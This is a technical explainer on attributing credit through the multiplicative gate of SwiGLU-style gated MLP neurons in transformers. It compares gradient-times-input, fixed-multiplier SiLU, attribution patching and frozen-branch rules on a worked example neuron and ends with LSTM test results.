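# Attributing contributions through the multiplicative gate in gated MLP layers

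## Gated MLP layers and the problem of crediting a product

Attribution in neural networks means dividing a model's output among the parts that produced it. Researchers use it to trace a language model's prediction back to the internal units that raised the predicted word's score, and then to the earlier units that activated them. This is easy where the model adds the units' contributions together. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a finance paper, illustrates the easy case with a company whose divisions are independent, so each division's contribution to total profit is its own profit. The paper's hard case has two features that produce no gain individually but a substantial gain together. The results alone don't determine how to divide that gain, though an equal split seems intuitive.

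The hard case arises at every neuron in the MLP layers of most current language models. These models are transformers, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is one of a transformer's two kinds of layer. In the gated version, each neuron computes two values from the same input and multiplies them. Assigning credit then requires dividing the product between the two values, and published methods divide it differently.

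### The residual stream

A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers, its embedding. The layers then revise that vector in turn. Attention layers, which consist of several attention heads, carry information from one token's position to another, while MLP layers work on each position separately. No layer overwrites the vector. Each one adds its own output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any point in the model it is a plain sum:

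x = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

Each c_i is the vector that one upstream component writes. The component can be an embedding, an attention head or a single neuron, since an attention layer's output is a sum over heads and an MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons.

Later layers read from the stream linearly. For a neuron with weight vector w, the reading is the dot product w·x. Since x is the sum of the components c_1, …, c_n, the reading equals w·c_1 + w·c_2 + … + w·c_n, and each component c_i contributes exactly w·c_i.

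Before each MLP layer the model normalises the stream, which in most recent models means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries. That divisor depends on all the components at once, so the reading is not strictly a sum. The usual remedy is to freeze the divisor, which means computing it as normal when the model runs but treating it as a constant in the backward pass. The backward pass works from output to input and calculates gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each internal quantity. A frozen quantity passes no credit to its inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze both the normalisation divisors and the attention patterns, which are the weights a head uses to mix positions, so that the direct interactions between their units become linear.

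A component that writes a very long vector raises the divisor and so shrinks every other component's reading. Freezing the normalisation leaves this influence out, but it makes each reading a sum of the components' contributions, so the normalisation stays frozen in everything that follows. If r is the frozen divisor, component i contributes w·c_i / r to a reading.

### One reading or two

In an older design, used in GPT-2, each MLP neuron computes a single number z from the normalised stream and applies a function called GELU, which is roughly zero for negative z and roughly z for positive z. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by GELU(z) and adds the result to the stream.

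The curve already complicates attribution a little, because the GELU of a sum is not the sum of the GELUs. But all the credit still passes through the single number z. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes this as a single branch, in which credit that arrives at the neuron goes back to the components that contributed to z, according to what each one contributed. The main problem arises when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because dividing by a tiny z would inflate every component's credit. The method prevents this by setting a minimum size for the divisor.

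A gated layer projects its input in two ways and multiplies the results. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested a family of such layers, building on the gated linear unit that Dauphin and colleagues had introduced a few years earlier. SwiGLU, the variant that became standard, has three weight matrices (a gate projection, an up projection and a down projection), while an ungated MLP layer has two. For one neuron, the computation is as follows.

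1. The gate projection gives the gate pre-activation g = w_gate·x / r.
2. The up projection gives the linear pre-activation u = w_up·x / r.
3. The gate passes through the SiLU curve, SiLU(g) = g·σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1.
4. The activation is the product h = SiLU(g)·u.
5. The down projection multiplies h by the neuron's output vector and adds the result to the residual stream.

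The gate branch is the path through the gate projection and the SiLU. The linear branch is the path through the up projection, which has no activation function. A gated neuron is a hidden unit whose activation is the product of the two branches.

When g is strongly negative, SiLU(g) is close to zero, so the neuron's output is too, almost regardless of u. When g is strongly positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the gate also scales the output, and doubling a large g roughly doubles it. In between, the curve dips slightly below zero. The linear reading u can be positive or negative, so h can be too. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that a neuron in older designs detects one direction in the stream, while a gated neuron detects two. In many neurons they also found what they call double checking, where the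 gate and up weight vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to stand for the same concept. A component that writes about that concept may well feed both branches.

Shazeer trained models of equal size and compute on a task of filling in missing text, giving the gated layers 2,048 hidden units instead of 3,072 to offset the third matrix. The plain ReLU layer reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 1.677, and SwiGLU reached 1.636. A bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear projections with no activation function, reached 1.648, so multiplication alone gave about seven tenths of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU,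 a close relative that replaces SiLU with GELU.

### Circuit graphs and the measurement of contributions

The credit that a method assigns goes into a circuit graph, whose nodes are model components and whose weighted edges measure how much one component contributes to another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, build such graphs with individual MLP neurons as nodes, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept only the nodes with at least 0.5% of the total score they were explaining, which left 257 neurons. A different rule for assigning credit can move a neuron across such a threshold, which adds it to the published explanation or removes it.

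The most direct way to test a component is to change its activation and measure the effect on the output. Activation patching does this by replacing one activation with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, runs the second as a reference, and then runs the second again with one saved activation pasted in. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

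The replacement value is the baseline against which the experiment measures a contribution, so the choice of baseline affects what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching the Colosseum prompt with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching with activations from an Italian version of the same prompt locates the parts that represent the language. Another option is to set the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. They consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

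Patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component, and large models have millions of neurons. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all the patches at once from two forward runs and one backward pass. The estimate for a component is the change in its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

estimated effect = (patched value − current value) · gradient

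Nanda estimates that the formula cuts computation by a factor of about 30,000 when patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. If the patched value is zero, the formula reduces, apart from its sign, to gradient-times-input, an older method that multiplies each activation by its gradient. Both methods treat the model as locally linear. Nanda found this approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Nanda also warned that it considers each change with everything else held fixed. It therefore misses interactions between components, which matter in a product because the effect of changing one factor depends entirely on the other.

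Another approach starts from a requirement on the credits themselves. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions relative to a baseline input. They require the contributions to sum to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness. In layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass credit backwards layer by layer, the corresponding property is called conservation. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, explain that conservation is meant to prevent credit from being lost or created as it passes through the layers. If each layer doubled the credit passing through it, a path through ten layers would look about a thousand times more important than it should.

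### Why the product has no unique split

Both readings of a gated neuron are sums over the same upstream components. Component i contributes a_i to g and b_i to u, so that g = Σ a_i and u = Σ b_i. The SiLU spoils the arithmetic slightly, because it bends g before the multiplication. A common simplification writes the SiLU as g times σ(g) and freezes σ(g) at the value it took in the actual run. With this fixed-multiplier SiLU the neuron becomes a constant times a product of two linear readings:

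h = σ(g) · (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n) · (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n)

With two components, the product (a_1 + a_2)·(b_1 + b_2) expands to a_1·b_1 + a_1·b_2 + a_2·b_1 + a_2·b_2. Component 1 supplies both factors of a_1·b_1, and component 2 supplies both factors of a_2·b_2, so each of these terms can be credited to a single component. The term a_1·b_2 takes its gate factor from component 1 and its linear factor from component 2, and it disappears if either is missing. If component 1 receives a fraction λ of this term and component 2 receives the remaining 1 − λ, the credits add up to the same total for every λ, so conservation doesn't help in choosing λ.

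Most of the terms are also mixed. If a neuron reads from 1,000 components, 1,000 of its terms come from a single component and 999,000 come from two different ones. Many of the mixed terms will be tiny, but nothing in the architecture makes them small as a group.

Sundararajan and colleagues found the same freedom in a more general form. Attributions can be computed by moving the inputs from the baseline to their actual values and, at each step, crediting the change in output to whichever input is moving. If the gate and the linear reading both start at zero and the gate rises first, their product stays at zero until the linear reading rises, so the linear reading gets all the credit, whereas the opposite order gives it all to the gate. Each route gives a different attribution, and all of them satisfy completeness. Choosing one route requires a further principle, such as equal credit for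 inputs with interchangeable roles.

Published methods share no rule for dividing credit between the gate and up projections. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send credit down the two projections with weights that must sum to 1 but are otherwise free. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) divides the signal equally at gated MLPs and at a further set of gates in Gemma-4. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the wider field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of that disagreement may not be error, since the methods define credit differently.

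### Removal effect and share

Some of the confusion comes from treating two quantities as one. A component's removal effect is the change in the output when a researcher sets the component to a baseline value and recomputes everything downstream. Its share is the part of the output credited to it when the shares of all components must add up to the whole output.

A small logical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how much removal effects can differ from shares of the output. Suppose the output is 1 only if components A and B are both on. When both are on, switching off either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1 and the two effects sum to twice the output. If the circuit instead outputs 1 when at least one component is on, switching off either one alone changes nothing, and the removal effects sum to zero. Shares would have to sum to 1 in both circuits.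 A gated neuron resembles the first circuit, since a zero in either branch makes its output zero.

Once the baseline is fixed, an experiment can measure a removal effect, but the effect can still mislead as a measure of importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over part of a task when a researcher disables the head that normally performs it. In one study, the rest of the network compensated for about 70% of the disabled head's work, so a removal experiment would have shown only the remaining 30%. An experiment cannot establish a share of the credit, even with a fixed baseline, because the share also depends on a convention for the mixed terms, and no measurement of the neuron can show which convention is right.

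### The example neuron

One small neuron is enough to show the differences. It takes input only from three upstream components, and its baseline is zero.

| Component | Contribution to g | Contribution to u | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | opens the gate |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | supplies the value |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | touches both |
| Total | 3 | 2 | |

An illustration from Gerstner and Schütze helps interpret the numbers. Suppose the gate responds to signs that a verb is due next and the linear reading responds to the word "review". Component 1 then carries evidence that a verb is due, but not which one. Component 2 carries evidence for "review" and no information about grammar. Component 3 adds some evidence for a verb, which opens the gate further, and some evidence against "review", which lowers the value that passes through.

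The sigmoid of 3 is about 0.953, so SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and the activation h = SiLU(3)·2 is about 5.72. Both readings and h are zero at the baseline, so any set of shares must sum to 5.72.

With σ(g) frozen at 0.953, the activation is 0.953 times the product 3·2 = 6. Expanding that product gives nine terms, four of which are non-zero. Component 1's gate contribution gives 6 when multiplied by component 2's value and −2 when multiplied by component 3's. Component 3's gate contribution gives 3 when multiplied by component 2's value and −1 when multiplied by its own. The −1 comes from component 3 alone, but the other three terms, which sum to 7, each depend on two components.

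## What gradients assign at a gated neuron

Gradient-times-input is the simplest way to credit the upstream components, because the product rule gives the gradients without requiring a choice about how to split the mixed terms. When the gate is open, the credits add up to roughly twice the activation. They estimate the effect of removing a component accurately for some components and very poorly for others, depending on whether the component feeds one branch or both.

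### The product rule

Component i reaches the activation h = SiLU(g)·u through both branches, so its credit has two parts.

1. In the gate branch, h changes with g at the rate SiLU'(g)·u, where SiLU'(g) is the slope of the curve at g. Component i contributes a_i to g and earns SiLU'(g)·u·a_i.
2. In the linear branch, h changes with u at the rate SiLU(g). Component i contributes b_i to u and earns SiLU(g)·b_i.

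credit of component i = SiLU'(g)·u·a_i + SiLU(g)·b_i

Each part of the gradient attribution holds the other branch at its actual value. Component 1's gate contribution is therefore multiplied by all of u, including what component 2 added, and component 2's linear contribution is multiplied by the full gate value, including what component 1 added. The mixed term, which depends on both components, is counted in full in each component's credit.

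The slope of the SiLU is σ(g)·(1 + g·(1 − σ(g))). Adding up the credits replaces the a_i by g and the b_i by u, which gives

sum of credits = SiLU'(g)·u·g + SiLU(g)·u = h·(2 + g·(1 − σ(g)))

The factor in brackets is approximately the percentage by which h grows when every contribution to the neuron grows by 1%. In the example neuron, where g = 3, the factor is 2.14. Conservation would require it to be 1.

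GELU gates behave in much the same way. GELU(g) is g·Φ(g), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor becomes 2 + g·φ(g)/Φ(g), where φ is the standard normal density.

| g | Factor with SiLU | Factor with GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| −2 | 0.24 | −2.75 |
| −3 | −0.86 | −7.85 |

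For large positive g, the SiLU is nearly a straight line through the origin, and the factor (total credit divided by h) approaches 2. The factor peaks at about 2.28 when g is about 1.28. At g of about −1.28, the SiLU reaches its minimum, where its slope is zero. Plain gradients conserve credit there, with a factor of 1, but only because they assign nothing to the gate branch and exactly h to the linear branch.

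When g is below about −2.2, the factor is negative, so the credits sum to a number with the opposite sign to the activation. Both numbers are small because the gate is almost closed. For example, with g = −3 and u = 2, h is −0.28 and the credits sum to +0.24. One such neuron rarely matters alone, but a layer has thousands of them.

### The fixed-multiplier SiLU

The variation in the factor comes from the SiLU, and the 2 comes from the product. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) separated these two problems while adapting relevance propagation to Mamba, a family of sequence models that also multiply one path by a SiLU gate. It showed that a plain gradient passes too much or too little credit through the SiLU. In our notation, the gate branch as a whole receives h plus an extra u·g²·σ'(g), where σ'(g) = σ(g)·(1 − σ(g)) is the slope of the sigmoid.

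Their remedy is the fixed-multiplier SiLU, which freezes σ(g). The credit becomes

credit of component i = σ(g)·u·a_i + σ(g)·g·b_i

and the sum is exactly 2h for every g. Relevance propagation has a name for this treatment, the identity rule, because all the credit that arrives at the output of the activation function moves unchanged to its input. Jafari and colleagues apply the same rule to GELU by freezing Φ(g), which makes the factor exactly 2 there as well. Jantsch and colleagues arrive at it by a different route: they replace the slope of the gate's activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, and for the SiLU that ratio is σ(g).

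*XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already used the same technique for attention. It found that gradient-times-input breaks conservation in attention heads and in normalisation, and it restored conservation in the heads by freezing the attention weights. Freezing them makes a head linear, but a gated neuron with a frozen sigmoid is still a product of g and u.

Arora and colleagues derive the remaining factor of 2 from the product rule and, separately, from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. With σ(g) frozen, doubling every contribution multiplies h by four, so h is homogeneous of degree 2. By Euler's theorem, gradient-times-input on a function of degree k adds up to k times the function, so it would triple the credit for a product of three inputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call the effect at the gate a "spurious doubling", and the usual correction halves the gradient at the product.

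Freezing σ(g) discards the part of the SiLU's slope that comes from σ(g) changing with g. This part contributes u·g·σ'(g)·a_i to component i's attribution. In the example neuron, that is 0.54 for component 1, 0.27 for component 3, and 0 for component 2, which doesn't contribute to g.

The plain gradient uses the tangent to the SiLU curve at g, while the fixed multiplier uses the straight line from the origin to the same point on the curve. The tangent is accurate for very small changes in g, and the line is accurate for removing all of g at once. At g = 3, the tangent has a slope of 1.09 and the line has a slope of 0.95. If one component supplied the example neuron's entire gate reading, removing it would remove the whole activation of 5.72. The fixed multiplier gives exactly that value, while the plain gradient gives 6.53. The plain gradient is closer to the removal effect for a component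 that supplies less than about five sixths of this neuron's gate reading.

The two slopes can also differ in sign. Both are positive when g is between −1.28 and 0, but below −1.28 the SiLU rises as g becomes more negative, so its true slope is negative while σ(g) stays positive. Suppose g = −3 and u = 2 again, and a component contributes +1 to g. Removing it raises h from −0.28 to −0.14, so the component lowers h by 0.14. The plain gradient assigns it −0.18, while the fixed multiplier assigns it +0.09, which has the wrong sign. The fixed multiplier is therefore somewhat less accurate locally, mostly at nearly closed gates, but its total no longer depends on g.

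In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the sum of the credits with the output score on individual examples, using a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters on film reviews and a vision model on photographs. With plain gradient-times-input, the sum was far from the output score in both models. Freezing the SiLU's multiplier and making similar repairs elsewhere, including the correction for doubling, brought the sum close to the score. They attributed the remaining gap to bias terms, which are constants that belong to no input.

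### Credits and removal effects in the example neuron

The example neuron has g = 3 and u = 2, with an activation of 5.72. Under a zero baseline, a component's removal effect is the change in activation when its contributions are subtracted from both g and u.

- Without component 1, g is 1 and u is 2. The activation falls to 1.46, a drop of 4.25.
- Without component 2, g is 3 and u is −1. The activation falls to −2.86, a drop of 8.57.
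- Without component 3, g is 2 and u is 3. The activation falls to 5.28, a drop of 0.43.

| Component | Plain gradient | Fixed-multiplier SiLU | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gate only) | 4.35 | 3.81 | 4.25 |
| 2 (linear only) | 8.57 | 8.57 | 8.57 |
| 3 (both) | −0.68 | −0.95 | 0.43 |
| Sum, before rounding | 12.24 | 11.43 | 13.26 |

All three sums are at least twice the activation. This is not a defect in the removal effects, because components 1 and 2 depend on each other, as in the circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its components are on. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2·3·4 = 24. Setting any one factor to zero removes the full 24, so the removal effects add up to 72. Gradient-times-input also assigns 24 to each factor.

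For component 2 the gradient is exact, because h is linear in u when the gate is fixed. For component 1 the plain gradient is off by 0.10, because it follows the tangent instead of the curve. Halving the credits of components like these to correct for the doubling would make them much worse estimates of removal effects.

Both gradient rules give component 3 the wrong sign. They score it as suppressing the neuron, but removing it lowers the activation slightly. In the expansion into terms, leaving out the frozen σ(g), component 3 shares terms of −2 and 3 with the other components and has a term of −1 to itself. Removal deletes each of these once, for a total of zero. The gradient reaches component 3 through both branches and includes its own term in each, so the total is −2 + 3 − 1 − 1 = −1, or −0.95 after multiplying by σ(g). The true removal effect of 0.43 comes from the change in the sigmoid,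 which falls from 0.953 to 0.881 when g drops from 3 to 2.

The error grows with the size of a component's own term. In the extreme case, one component supplies both readings entirely, so a_i = g and b_i = u. Removing it takes the activation from h to zero, so its removal effect is h. The fixed-multiplier gradient assigns it 2h, or 11.43 for a neuron with these readings, and the plain gradient assigns it 12.24. If two components supply the same readings instead, one per branch, each has a removal effect of h, and 2h is the correct total. The gradient total is the same in both cases because it depends only on g and u, not on which components supplied them.

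Components that write to both branches are probably common in trained models, given how many double-checking neurons Gerstner and Schütze found. When a component's two contributions push h in the same direction, the gradient overstates the effect of removing the component. When they push in opposite directions, as in component 3, two large credits nearly cancel, and a moderate error can reverse the sign of the total. Component 3 would then appear as an inhibitor in a circuit graph that colours edges by sign.

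Evidence from whole models suggests that plain gradients are a poor guide to which inputs matter. Jantsch and colleagues ranked input tokens by several methods in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a SwiGLU model. They then blanked out either the top-ranked tokens or all the others, and combined the two effects on the probability of the correct answer into one score. Input-times-gradient scored 8.69 on completing factual statements, against 8.56 for a random ranking, and 1.69 against 1.49 on film reviews. It was clearly better than random only on questions about a supplied passage, where it scored 29.15 against 1.75. A gradient that reaches the input has passed through every attention layer and normalisation as well as every gated neuron, so these results don't show how much of the failure comes from the multiplication in the gated neurons.

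### Attribution patching and the missing cross term

Researchers usually apply attribution patching to two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted one that differs in some detail. Both readings can then move only part of the way to zero.

Write s for the gate value SiLU(g), so that h = s·u. If s changes by Δs and u by Δu, the product changes by

Δh = u·Δs + s·Δu + Δs·Δu

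Attribution patching keeps the first two terms on the right. It drops the cross term Δs·Δu, which exists only when both branches move.

Suppose that s falls from 2 on the clean prompt to 0.5 on the corrupted one, and u falls from 3 to 1. The activation falls from 6 to 0.5, so the true change is −5.5. An estimate from the clean run multiplies each change by the other factor's clean value:

3·(−1.5) + 2·(−2) = −8.5

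An estimate from the corrupted run predicts the change in the opposite direction, using the corrupted values:

1·1.5 + 0.5·2 = 2.5

The true change in that direction is 5.5. One estimate is too large by 3 and the other is too small by 3, which is the size of the cross term, (−1.5)·(−2). For a pure product, the average of the two sizes is exactly right, and integrated gradients make use of this.

Nanda describes the method with gradients from the corrupted run and notes that it works the same way in the other direction, while *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) takes the gradient at the clean run. On this neuron, the choice of run changes the estimated effect by a factor of more than three. If the corrupted prompt closed the gate completely and also took u to zero, the clean-run estimate would be −12 for a true change of −6, and the corrupted-run estimate would be zero.

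These estimates use gradients with respect to the gate value, so they ignore the curvature of the SiLU. Gate values of 2 and 0.5 correspond to SiLU inputs g of about 2.22 and 0.74. Taking the gradient with respect to g changes the estimates to −8.87 and 2.24. Each error was 3, and these changes add about 0.4 and 0.3. At an open gate, most of the error comes from the multiplication.

Patching one branch alone produces no cross term. Replacing s and leaving u at 3 changes the activation by −4.5, and replacing u and leaving s at 2 changes it by −4. The clean-run estimate is correct in both cases, but it is wrong when a single upstream component changes both s and u, because it adds the two effects and leaves out the cross term.

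This is the neglect of interactions that Nanda warned about, using the example of an attention head that needs two facts at once: which names are present and which one is repeated. Activation patching has a related weakness, because patching only one of the two facts may show no effect. This is a reason to choose prompts that differ in one feature. For the neuron that detects "review" where a verb is expected, a pair of prompts that changed the word but kept the grammar the same would change u and barely change the gate, so the estimate would be good.

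Nanda also expected trouble in circuits that rely heavily on MLP layers, in early layers followed by many steps of computation, and wherever a patch moves a nonlinear function out of a flat region. Nanda described these as speculations with limited empirical support, and the experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has no gated neurons. Nanda's list of the transformer's main nonlinearities includes the product of attention weights and values but not the product that gated models add at every MLP neuron.

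A closed gate lies in a flat region of SiLU, so the gradient there can miss the effect of opening it. Suppose g is −6 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted prompt, while u stays at 2. The activation h = SiLU(g)·u rises from −0.03 to 5.72, but the gradient at g = −6 predicts a change of −0.22. The estimate misses almost the whole effect and has the wrong sign. Kramár and colleagues found similar false negatives in attention, where the gradient understates the importance of the quantities that determine a saturated attention weight. They recomputed the attention weights exactly for each patch and used the gradient only for the rest of the model. The same approach at a gated neuron would compute h from the patched values of g and u, then multiply the change in h by the gradient with respect to h. This would also restore the cross term, but it would require a separate calculation for each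 pair of component and neuron.

Kramár and colleagues traced other false negatives to cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later layers. A small relative error in either effect can then shrink the estimated total by orders of magnitude. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter and checking the highest-ranked components with real patches. This catches components whose effects are overestimated, such as one that supplies both branches, but doesn't recover components whose estimates are wrongly near zero.

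*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a general formula for the cross term. If a patch changes an activation by a vector δ, the error of attribution patching is ½·δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. For the product s·u, the second derivative is 0 with respect to each factor alone and 1 with respect to the pair. The error is therefore exactly Δs·Δu, and a second-order correction removes it completely. The correction takes one more backward pass for each component.

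They also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the two-run example, it is 3/8.5 = 0.35 from the clean end and 3/2.5 = 1.2 from the corrupted end. A threshold of 0.3, one of those they tested, would flag both estimates. In their tests on Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad.

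They measured the error in current architectures by averaging it over the five components with the largest true effects and dividing by the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 19.8% for predicting which of two people receives an object and 53.2% for recalling facts. The single second-order correction cut the error to 8.4% on the first task but only to 50.5% on the second, so missing second-order terms account for little of the error on facts. On Gemma-2-9B, which has GELU gates, the correction reduced the error on facts from 60.8% to 57.0%.

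Models without gates have large errors too. Zhang and Wang measured errors of 18.1% and 44.1% on two tasks in GPT-2. Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and activation patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. The product is one source of error among several, and the curvature at the patched unit barely predicts the total error. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of a neuron's activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting for local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Treating one gated neuron exactly therefore corrects the credit at that neuron, but the effect of a patch in an early layer still passes through the products in every later layer.

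## Freezing one branch

Gradient-times-input counts every term of the expanded product twice, once through each branch. Freezing one branch removes one of these counts, so the total falls from about 2h to h. However, each mixed term then goes entirely to the component that supplied its factor in the unfrozen branch.

### The two frozen rules

Freezing the gate works as follows.

1. The forward pass computes g, u and h as usual.
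2. The backward pass treats SiLU(g) as a fixed number, so h is that number times u.
3. Since u is the sum of the b_i, component i receives SiLU(g)·b_i.
4. The credits sum to SiLU(g)·u, which is h.

Freezing the linear branch also requires the fixed-multiplier SiLU, because h is still nonlinear in g when u is constant. Component i then receives credit σ(g)·u·a_i, and the credits sum to σ(g)·u·g, which is again h.

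| Component | Gate frozen | Linear branch frozen | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gate only) | 0 | 3.81 | 4.25 |
| 2 (linear only) | 8.57 | 0 | 8.57 |
| 3 (both) | −2.86 | 1.91 | 0.43 |
| Sum, before rounding | 5.72 | 5.72 | 13.26 |

With the gate frozen, component 1 gets zero attribution, although removing it would reduce the activation by about three quarters. If the neuron detects "review" where a verb is due, the circuit graph includes the evidence for the word but omits the evidence that a verb is due. Freezing the linear branch instead has the opposite result. Component 3 is a strong suppressor under one rule and a supporter under the other.

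The two columns add up to the fixed-multiplier gradient, and their average is the equal split. Jantsch and colleagues allow a family of rules in which the weights on the two projections must sum to 1. The frozen rules are the two extremes of this family.

Each frozen credit also corresponds to an experiment on a single branch. Subtracting component 3's contribution from u while leaving g alone raises the activation from 5.72 to 8.57, giving the credit of −2.86 in the table. Frozen-gate credits always match the effect of such a removal exactly, because h is linear in u. Frozen-linear credits only approximate the effect of removing a component from the gate. That effect is 4.25 for component 1, compared with a credit of 3.81, and 2.19 for component 3, compared with a credit of 1.91.

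### Implementation with a stop-gradient

Neither rule needs a special backward pass. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that a stop-gradient is enough. This is the operation that freezes a value, called detach in the PyTorch library. Their proof, in the notation used here, replaces the activation with

ĥ = stop(SiLU(g)) · u

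The value of ĥ equals h, so the model's output doesn't change. Let D be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Under gradient-times-input, the neuron's credit is D·h. The gradient with respect to u is D·SiLU(g), and multiplying it by u gives D·SiLU(g)·u = D·h, so all of the neuron's credit goes to the linear branch. The gate branch gets none because the gradient with respect to the gate is zero.

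A stop-gradient on σ(g) implements the fixed-multiplier SiLU in the same way, and adding one on u gives the frozen-linear rule:

ĥ = stop(u) · stop(σ(g)) · g

Gradient-times-input is also numerically cleaner than explicit relevance propagation because it involves no division. The explicit method divides by each neuron's reading and adds a small constant to keep the divisor away from zero, and that constant absorbs some of the credit.

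### The signal-take-all rule

The frozen-gate rule comes from work on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were widely used for language before transformers. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory:

new memory = forget gate · old memory + input gate · signal

The signal usually passes through tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. The gates are computed with a sigmoid, so their values lie between 0 and 1. A third gate, the output gate, scales what leaves the memory. Every step therefore contains several products, and relevance propagation had no rule for them.

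In 2017 Arras and three co-authors proposed giving all the credit at such a product to the signal and none to the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) call this the signal-take-all rule in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. Their first justification is that gates are designed to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

Their second justification is mathematical. Deep Taylor decomposition, a framework for deriving propagation rules, models the credit at a unit as a simple function of the unit's inputs. It then expands that function around a nearby point where the function is zero, and each input's first-order term becomes its share. If g is the pre-activation of the gate and v that of the signal, the model is

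R(g, v) = k · σ(g) · tanh(v)

where the constant k makes R equal to the credit that arrived. The argument has four steps.

1. The sigmoid is positive everywhere, so R is zero only where v = 0.
2. The zero nearest to the actual point (g, v) is (g, 0), which has the same gate and no signal.
3. The gate's term is the slope of R in the g direction at that zero, multiplied by the change in g. Both factors are zero, so the gate's share is zero.
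4. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the signal's term is k·σ(g)·v.

The signal's term differs from the credit to be shared because tanh flattens out. At v = 2, the term is about twice the credit. The two are equal if the signal has no activation function, as in the linear branch of SwiGLU.

The same rule is already standard in transformer attention. Arras and colleagues (2025) point out that freezing the attention patterns, as *XAI for Transformers* does, is signal-take-all with the attention weight as the gate and the value vector as the signal. The Taylor argument carries over well here because the softmax makes attention weights always positive.

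### Tests on LSTMs

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compares signal-take-all with three other ways of dividing the credit at a product. The equal rule gives half to each factor. The proportional rule gives p/(p + q) to a gate with value p and q/(p + q) to a signal with value q. The absolute-value rule does the same with |p| and |q|.

Their first test used arithmetic, where the correct credits are known. Each step of the input sequence has two slots, one of which contains a random number. The number is in the same slot at all but two steps, and the network has to add the numbers at those two steps or subtract the second from the first. For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs with one memory cell each on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. A good explanation should give credit only to the two relevant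 steps, in proportion to their numbers.

| Rule | Addition: correlation with the two numbers | Addition: credit on the two steps | Subtraction: correlation with the two numbers | Subtraction: credit on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.95% | 0.985, −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Equal | 0.290, 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077, −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Proportional | 0.008, 0.101 | 18.1% | 0.031, −0.084 | 15.0% |
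| Absolute-value | 0.070, 0.124 | 18.0% | 0.012, −0.230 | 15.1% |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.979, −0.988 | 98.3% |

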